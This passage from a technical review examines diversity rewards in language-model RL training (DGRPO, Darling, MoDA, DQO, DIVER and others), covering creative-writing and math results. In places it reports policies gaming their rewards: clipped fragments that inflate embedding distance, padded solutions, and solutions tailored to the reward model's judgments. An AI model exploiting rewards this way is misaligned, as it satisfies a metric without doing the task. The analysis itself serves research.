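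The paper also describes all its models as trained with standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues removed that division from Darling because it reduced both quality and variety. If Albalak and colleagues kept it, they tested a weaker version of Darling. A cleaner test would use the same quality term and the same form of advantage for both diversity measures.

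### More distance without more answers

Albalak and colleagues also trained DGRPO with an extra factor in the reward, the response's deviation from the untrained model's answers. Diversity by the usual embedding measure rose from 26.0 to 34.0, and the Vendi score rose from 4.36 to 5.98. The Vendi score uses the eigenvalues of the similarity table to estimate how many completely different answers would be as varied as the set.

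Average embedding distance rose by almost a third, but the number of distinct clusters fell from 37.1 to 33.4, and quality fell from 87.5 to 77.3. The margins of error on the two cluster counts overlap, so the number of different answers may not have fallen, but it did not increase. Evaluating with a different encoder did not reveal the problem, because the second encoder responded to the same change in the text.

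An appendix on style suggests what that change was. It covers only the models trained with deviation.

| Feature of the answers | Untrained | DGRPO | Darling | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Share using a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Share using bold type | 81% | 0.5% | 88% | 40% |

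DGRPO's answers shrank to less than a tenth of their original length. The model wrote one line about neon and advertisements when asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices. A short answer is ideal for the prompt "Name one UFC fighter", and the model gave a name and a nickname. Other answers were too short to be useful. When asked for a well-regarded job, the model answered "leadership, vision, execution", which isn't a job, and the judge gave it 17 out of 100. A reply about the coolest unsolved problem, "primes + even numbers = infinity", scored 11 for quality but had a deviation of 46, one of the higher values among the printed examples.

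Shortening an answer can increase its distance from the others without adding an idea. Ordinary answers to the same prompt share an introduction, an explanation and a register, which contribute to the common part of their embeddings. By the formula given earlier, if the common part makes up 0.7 of each embedding's squared length and the specific parts are at right angles, the answers are 0.3 apart. If deleting the shared material reduces the common part to 0.5, the distance rises to 0.5, even though the answers still recommend the same things. Albalak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits both the short answers and the flat cluster count.

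The deviation factor strengthens the incentive to write clipped prose because one change in style can increase two distances that are multiplied in the reward. If clipped prose makes a response 30% more distant from its group and 30% more distant from the untrained model's answers, its reward rises by 30% under plain DGRPO and by 69% with deviation. The style table has no column for plain DGRPO, so part of the shortening may have happened before deviation was added to the reward. The cluster count is also less certain for these fragments than for ordinary answers, since the people who labelled the classifier's training pairs mostly compared fuller responses.

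With deviation added, Darling's answers instead grew by more than half, and 86% of them contained a list. Deviation rewards any departure from the original model, so it can reward heavily formatted analyses as well as fragments. Unlike DGRPO, Darling produced more distinct clusters with deviation (28.1, up from 20.5), and it lost only about five points of quality.

### Two attempts to repair the trade-off

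Albalak and colleagues tried to recover DGRPO's quality by raising the quality term to a higher power. Exponents of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gave quality scores of 77.3, 76.5, 80.1 and 78.2, with almost no change in variety. They conclude that reweighting quality has little influence on the balance between quality and variety.

The gate's settings may be a simpler explanation. Its midpoint is a reward-model score of −5 and its width is 1, so a response that scores 0 already has a quality term of 0.993, or 0.987 when squared. If most responses score well above −5, the exponent has almost no effect, and a mediocre answer gets nearly as much reward as an excellent one. Raising the midpoint would have been a better test of whether DGRPO can protect quality.

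They also gave DGRPO with deviation larger groups, so that each response had more neighbours to differ from.

| Responses per group | Deviation | Diversity | Distinct clusters | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 |
| 16 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 74.7 |
| 32 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 81.5 |
| 64 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 69.1 |

At 64 responses per group, the answers were further from the untrained model's than at any other group size, but also closer to one another. The policy had moved away from its starting point while becoming less diverse, which is the weakness of deviation described earlier.

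The quality scores go down, up and down again, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of group size. The reported margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between runs, so 32 may not be the best group size. The results suggest that more samples won't fix a reward that favors the wrong kind of difference, though the experiment didn't test larger groups with plain DGRPO, which had the better results.

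### The method the comparison was meant to promote

DGRPO and Darling were baselines in this paper, which was written to promote creative priming. In this method, GRPO trains one model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each prompt. A second, frozen model then answers the prompt with the primer included in its input. For the time-traveller prompt, one primer suggested focusing on a single object that shouldn't exist in the new era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands in its cracks.

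Creative priming has its largest advantage on the filtered count. This measure discards any answer that scores below the untrained model's average quality for that prompt or lies within a cosine distance of 0.2 of any of 64 answers from the untrained model, then counts the distinct clusters among the rest. After filtering, 16.1 of creative priming's 39.5 clusters remain, compared with only 6.0 of DGRPO's 37.1.

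That comparison undervalues DGRPO if the concern is homogenisation. The filter discards a good answer if the original model gave something similar even once in 64 attempts, so a policy that gave all of the original model's answers equally often would score close to zero. The filter probably removes most of DGRPO's answers for this reason, because their average distance from the nearest original answer is only 14.1, below the cut-off of 20. With the deviation reward, the average rises to 25.6, and low quality becomes the more likely reason for rejection. The unfiltered results are much closer. DGRPO without the deviation reward differs from creative priming by 2.4 clusters and 0.7 points of quality, both within the margins of error.

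Creative priming is a clearer improvement when deviation is part of the reward. It reached 45.3 clusters with a quality of 85.7, whereas DGRPO lost ten points of quality and gained no clusters. Creative priming also earns its reward from embedding distances, between answers to the same primer and between answers to different primers, but the model that writes the answers is frozen, which probably explains the better result. The frozen model keeps writing more or less normal prose, so the primer has to change what the answer is about, and training can't teach the model to write in fragments. The answers did become shorter, with longer sentences, but their use of common words such as "the" and "of" stayed closer to the original than DGRPO's or Darling's did.

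The quality judge may have helped too. One of its six general criteria is surprise, so an unusual answer can earn credit for both quality and variety. Creative priming needs two generations for every answer, so it takes more compute to use than a model trained directly.

### Giving each response its own role

*Forty Shades of Blue* proposes MoDA, a method that combines numbered roles with a gated nearest-neighbour reward. A user gets varied answers from the trained model by supplying different roles, such as "You are role 3". Without a role, the model is meant to give a single good answer.

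The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after training, with its hidden reasoning off and on. In HypoBench, the model proposes a hypothesis that could explain a dataset, and in PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a plausible future paper. Each quality score uses the benchmark's own scale.

| Test | Distance, reasoning off | Quality, reasoning off | Distance, reasoning on | Quality, reasoning on |
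|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat prompts | 0.132 → 0.482 | – | 0.136 → 0.909 | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

With reasoning off, MoDA doubled the distance between answers on NoveltyBench and raised their quality. It beat DivPO, the preference method that picks diverse winners, on both measures; DivPO reached a distance of 0.380 and a quality of 4.87 on the same prompts. On HypoBench, the answers moved much further apart and lost a little quality. On PreScience, distance barely changed and quality fell slightly.

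The paper's main claim, that MoDA beats every alternative on both diversity and quality, rests on the held-out chat prompts. For those prompts, "quality" is the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests, such as grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which it took without a role. It is not a rating of the chat answers. With reasoning off, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. This is useful evidence that training didn't damage the model's ordinary abilities, but it doesn't show whether the varied chat answers were any good.

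This matters most when reasoning is on. Accuracy without a role rose slightly, from 75.8% to 76.8%, but NoveltyBench quality fell by almost a third. The distance of 0.909 between answers to the same question is suspiciously large, about the same as Jiang and colleagues found between randomly paired answers. The comparison is rough because the encoders may differ, but some of these answers probably no longer responded closely to the prompt. They evidently passed the quality gate often enough for the policy to keep producing them.

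Two examples, both with reasoning off, can be checked without an encoder. Out of 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA gave 40 different shades and the untrained model gave 18. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. MoDA's answers are more varied, though four of the titles contain "night" and not all six books obviously belong on such lists.

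Most of the gain in variety seems to come from training with the gated distance reward rather than from the roles the method is named for. In the paper's ablations, assigning roles to the untrained model raised its distance on the chat prompts only from 0.132 to 0.145. Training every response under the same role reached 0.239, compared with 0.257 for six roles.

### Emotional arcs and story openings

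Many different stories can share an emotional arc (how feeling rises and falls over the story) or a type of opening, and ordinary diversity measures may miss these patterns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that both arcs and openings became less varied during training, even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity.

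The abstract mentions "diversity-preserving post-training techniques" without naming any, so a distance reward may not have been among those tested. It also doesn't give the size of the effect. The finding is a reason to check for these patterns in models trained with a distance reward, but it doesn't show that such models have them.

The suggested cause would apply to distance rewards, however. The paper tentatively attributes the narrowing to implicit signals in the preference data, which the model exploits and training amplifies. If a reward model slightly prefers stories that move from loss to hope, for example, a policy can earn that small bonus on every story while varying the characters, setting and vocabulary enough to keep the embeddings apart. The distance reward would discourage the shared arc only if the arc noticeably affected the embedding, and a single vector for a whole story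 may barely reflect the order of its emotions.

The DQO stories about retired people looking back on their lives fit this pattern. Each story has new names and professions, but the situation is much the same.

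## Results on mathematical reasoning

Programs can check answers to mathematics problems, so accuracy scores don't depend on a reward model or a judge. Several diversity rewards have produced small gains in accuracy. There is much less evidence that these gains come from new ways of solving problems, and the most direct test found fewer solution methods after training than before.

### Why variety might raise accuracy

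With an outcome reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. Suppose the usual method always fails on a hard problem and a less common one works 30% of the time. If the policy uses the less common method in 2% of its responses, a group of eight will contain a correct solution about 5% of the time. If it uses that method in 20% of its responses, the figure is 39%. Keeping several methods in use therefore lets GRPO learn from more groups, which can raise accuracy even on the first attempt.

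A distance reward given only to correct responses can help with harder problems only indirectly. When only one response in a group is correct, the bonus raises its reward, but GRPO cancels the increase by dividing by the standard deviation. The bonus therefore changes the update only if at least two responses are correct. It can keep the policy using uncommon methods on problems it already solves, and any benefit on harder problems depends on those methods also working there.

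Variety can also help after training, when a user can check several attempts. If a policy solves a given problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems.

### How pass@k can rise without new methods

A higher pass@k at the same pass@1 shows that success is spread over more problems, which could result from new methods or from inconsistency. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, a policy that always solves the first and never the second has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A policy that solves each problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. This second policy may use only one method for each problem and make random arithmetic errors.

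At very large k, a model can also succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in a thousand attempts is still weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

### DRA-GRPO's gain, problem by problem

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 problems and measured first-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks. DRA-GRPO divides each reward by the response's total similarity to its group. Adding this adjustment to GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, to 56.7%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO raised the average by 2.2 points, to 58.2%.

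The average weights all benchmarks equally, though AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40. The entire gain over GRPO comes from a net four problems: two on AIME24 (6.7 points), one on AMC23 (2.5 points) and one of the 500 on MATH-500 (0.2 points). Scores on the other two benchmarks didn't change. The gain over Dr. GRPO is broader, with 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on OlympiadBench, but about 70% of it comes from one AIME24 problem and two AMC23 problems (5 points).

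The paper reports one score per model, without error bars or repeated training runs. Each average has a standard error of about two points from the two small benchmarks alone, though comparing models on the same problems removes part of this error. Open-RS3, an earlier model trained on the same number of problems without a diversity reward, averages 56.3%, only 0.4 points below DRA-GRPO.

All eight of the paper's comparisons favour the method. They cover two versions of GRPO, each with the standard setup, a second encoder, a determinant in place of the sum, and a larger model. But six of the eight use the same two baseline runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all six variants would look good. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, has its own baselines, and its gains were 0.9 and 0.8 points. Gains of that size could be real, but it would take repeated runs to tell. The paper also reports results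 only for first attempts, which don't show whether the policy's answers became more varied.

### DQO on grade-school problems

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues measured performance over repeated attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward model because DQO with an outcome reward had led to padded answers.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 77.0% | 92.6% |
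| DQO, default settings | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, diversity weight 2 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| DQO, diversity weight 5 | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| DQO, diversity weight 2, half identity weight | 78.0% | 93.2% |

At its default settings, DQO solved 3.3 percentage points more of the GSM8K test problems within ten attempts than GRPO did, and almost the same share on the first attempt. The difference is about 44 of the 1,319 problems, too many to be explained by the choice of problems. A method that favours unlikely responses did worse than GRPO, at 80.4%.

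The entropy bonus, which uses no encoder, beat default DQO at both pass@1 and pass@10. At the stronger settings in the table, DQO leads the entropy bonus by at most 1.0 point at pass@1 and 0.7 points at pass@10, each about the standard error of a single score. The comparison also favors DQO, because the team tried at least twelve settings for it and didn't tune the entropy bonus. On this benchmark there is no good reason to prefer embedding distance to entropy, although the same entropy bonus did badly on everyday instructions.

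### Distance between strategies inside one response

Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou (2026), in *SD-E²*, apply distance differently. Their policy writes several labelled strategies in a single response, each with its own result, and then a final answer. If no strategy reaches the correct result, the response earns

the smaller of β and ρ · (number of distinct strategies) · (average distance between strategies)

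where ρ sets the rate and β is a cap. A strategy counts as distinct if its cosine similarity to every distinct strategy before it is at most 0.8. With three distinct strategies, an average distance of 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the response earns 0.09. If any strategy is correct, the response gets a fixed bonus of 1 instead, so a policy can't gain by staying wrong in interesting ways.

This reward encourages a wider search within one attempt, but it doesn't counter homogenisation. It doesn't compare one response with another, so a policy could write the same five strategies in the same words every time and still receive the full reward.

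On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the distance reward reached 82.0%, against 76.8% for GRPO with rewards for correctness, format and length. The fairer comparison is with a version that rewards the number of strategies but ignores the distance between them. That version scored 80.5%, so distance accounts for about 1.5 points, or 20 problems. The 95% intervals overlap. Mishra and colleagues say the improvement was consistent across random seeds but don't report those results.

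They also report that the model found 9.8 "semantically distinct strategies" per problem, but the formula for that figure counts every complete strategy block, whether or not it differs from the others. The responses averaged 291 tokens. Even before subtracting the labels and the final answer, that leaves fewer than 30 tokens per strategy, which is enough for a line of arithmetic but hardly for a separate solution.

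On AIME problems, accuracy rose from 9.9% with the counting reward to 13.3% with the distance reward, a difference of six or seven problems out of 193. The number of strategies fell slightly, from 2.70 to 2.60. The strategies may have become more different from each other, but the paper doesn't report this.

### DIVER's results without embeddings

DIVER measures diversity by word overlap or by formulas that no other response contains, so its results are not direct evidence about embedding distance, but they show what a diversity reward restricted to correct answers can achieve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Combining both measures gave 43.1%, compared with 41.8% for a method that stops entropy from collapsing and 40.7% for GRPO with a looser clipping rule. They averaged 32 attempts per problem on the small benchmarks, so these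 scores are steadier than DRA-GRPO's.

DIVER's lead is larger with repeated attempts, but the table reporting it has problems. The GRPO baseline's score on the Minerva benchmark falls from 59.3% with 16 attempts to 54.9% with 32, although extra attempts can't lower the chance of solving a problem. Two of the printed averages also don't match the benchmark scores beside them. Without Minerva, the average pass@32 across the other five benchmarks is 72.9% for DIVER, 70.2% for the GRPO baseline and 69.6% for the entropy method. DIVER's largest lead on any of these five is 6.7 points on AIME25, which amounts to two problems.

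With 1,024 attempts, DIVER solved 86.7% of AIME24, the untrained model 80.0%, and the GRPO baseline 76.7%. This fits the idea that ordinary training loses some solutions that DIVER keeps, but each score differs from the next by only one or two problems.

An earlier experiment in the same paper was designed to isolate the effect of diversity. For each problem, the team sampled twice as many responses as it needed and trained one model on the more diverse half and another on the less diverse half. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics. However, selecting for diversity also changed the mix of correct and incorrect responses. In the high-diversity training, the share of groups that were entirely right was 1.1 points lower, and the share that were entirely wrong was 3.1 points lower. More groups therefore contained both right and wrong responses. GRPO learns from these mixed groups,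 so their increase alone could explain the gain.

### Embedding rewards against entropy and rarity

The studies so far each tested a method against baselines that its own designers set up. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, compared several diversity methods as baselines for their own. They trained all of them on the same 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, kept the settings shared with GRPO identical, and otherwise followed each original paper. These are the averages over six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

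| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.055 |
| Unlikely responses favoured | 23.8% | 56.5% | 0.098 |
| Entropy bonus on correct answers | 38.5% | 59.1% | 0.074 |
| DQO | 33.0% | 56.4% | 0.206 |
| Replay of stored solutions | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.064 |

DQO raised the embedding distance to 2.7 times the untrained model's but scored below that model on both accuracy measures. If the extra distance had come from useful new methods, those methods should have raised pass@8.

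The partial exception is GSM8K, where DQO's pass@8 was 92.3%, above GRPO's 91.1%. The DQO team also found DQO ahead of GRPO. But the model already scored 92.3% before training, so DQO preserved its pass@8 without improving it. On the harder MATH-500, DQO's pass@8 was five points below GRPO's.

The comparison may be unfair to DQO. The paper describes training with outcome rewards, and if DQO was trained that way too, the policy could have padded its solutions, which would explain why embedding distances were large but accuracy was poor. The ranking also depends on the model. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, pass@8 collapsed to 18.9% with the entropy bonus and reached 29.8% with DQO, both far below GRPO's 45.4%. None of the three bonuses looks safe to use on a new model at its published settings.

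A smaller trial in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also does not settle whether a novelty bonus or an entropy bonus works better. Both peaked at a pass@32 of 28.0%, but the entropy run got worse after step 5, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. The paper leaves a full-scale comparison with entropy and rarity bonuses to future work.

The best method in the table uses embeddings to choose which solutions to store, rather than as a reward. Before training, the team samples 128 solutions to each problem from the initial model and keeps up to three correct ones with widely separated embeddings. During training, it trains the policy on a stored solution whenever that solution becomes less likely than it was at the start. This can reinforce a method that no longer appears in any group, which distance rewards can't do. In the team's toy simulations, a correct method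 fell below one expected sample per group in 832 of 900 runs, and only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 updates.

### Counting the methods

None of these results measures how many methods the policies used. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different view of it, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. The language model that sorts the solutions has been checked much better than most judges in this field. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, and on the 64 pairs where the human annotators agreed with each other, it differed from them only twice.

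Two models were trained on MATH with GRPO, DQO and both forms of DIVER. Accuracy was measured on OlympiadBench. The last column shows the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| | GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| | DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 |
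| | DIVER, word overlap | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| | DIVER, formulas | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| | GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| | DQO | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| | DIVER, word overlap | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| | DIVER, formulas | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the model it started from. On the smaller model, DQO and the formula version of DIVER kept slightly more approaches than GRPO, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the larger model, all three diversity rewards kept fewer approaches than GRPO.

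The table also shows that pass@k was a poor stand-in for the number of approaches in this one experiment. GRPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 by four points while the number of approaches fell by 22%. The word-overlap version of DIVER raised pass@32 by another 1.5 points but produced even fewer approaches.

Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the increase in DIVER's word-overlap measure between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. Formula variety also rose sharply within approaches but barely between them. A policy can evidently write new formulas without changing its method, which is a bad sign for *DSDR* (2026). *DSDR* averages cosine distance with a formula measure, partly because rewording a solution doesn't change its formulas.

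The count covers only the 150 problems that every version of the smaller model solved at least 16 times, so they are fairly easy, whereas OlympiadBench is hard. A policy could in principle lose methods on easy problems and gain them on hard ones, which had too few correct solutions to be included in the count.

A separate test showed that using different approaches helps when a model has them. The team prompted models to follow specific approaches, then compared sets with the same number of solutions but different numbers of approaches. The sets with more approaches had higher pass@k for all three models tested. The diversity rewards, however, failed to produce this variety of approaches.

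Directly rewarding different approaches did not make the solutions more varied. When the team replaced DIVER's measure with a reward based on how a second language model sorted the solutions, the independent judge found only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches, compared with 1.79 under GRPO. In every run, the model that computed the reward rated the solutions as more varied than the independent judge did, so the policy had apparently learned to produce solutions that model would count as different. First-attempt accuracy still rose from 27.8% to between 29.4% and 29.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such gains come from new methods.

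### The missing ablation

No study of embedding-distance rewards shows that an accuracy gain came from new solution methods. The more encouraging counts come from the strategy-based rewards of Orney and colleagues and of Hu, Wang and colleagues, but those counts have the gaps described earlier.

A convincing experiment would start by training the same model in four ways, each with several random seeds:

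- with the outcome reward alone
- with a distance reward for correct solutions
- with the same distance values shuffled among the correct solutions in each group
- with distances measured only between solutions that use the same method

If the shuffled version does as well as the real one, the embeddings help no more than noise in the reward would. If the same-method version does as well, variation in how the policy writes up or carries out a method is enough to produce the same results.

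The experimenters would then sample a few hundred attempts at each test problem from every model. A judge that was not used in training, and that people had checked, would label the method in each attempt, whether or not the attempt was correct. Finally, the experimenters would recompute pass@1 and pass@k, with the same k, using only the attempts whose method the outcome-only model also used.

A model's benchmark score can rise by the same amount whether the model gets better at a method it already uses or starts using a new one. Suppose the outcome-only model always uses method A on a problem and solves it 10% of the time, while the distance-trained model solves it 20% of the time. If the distance-trained model's attempts with method A also succeed 20% of the time, it has become better at method A. If they still succeed 10% of the time, but a fifth of its attempts now use method B and 60%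 of those succeed, the whole gain comes from method B.
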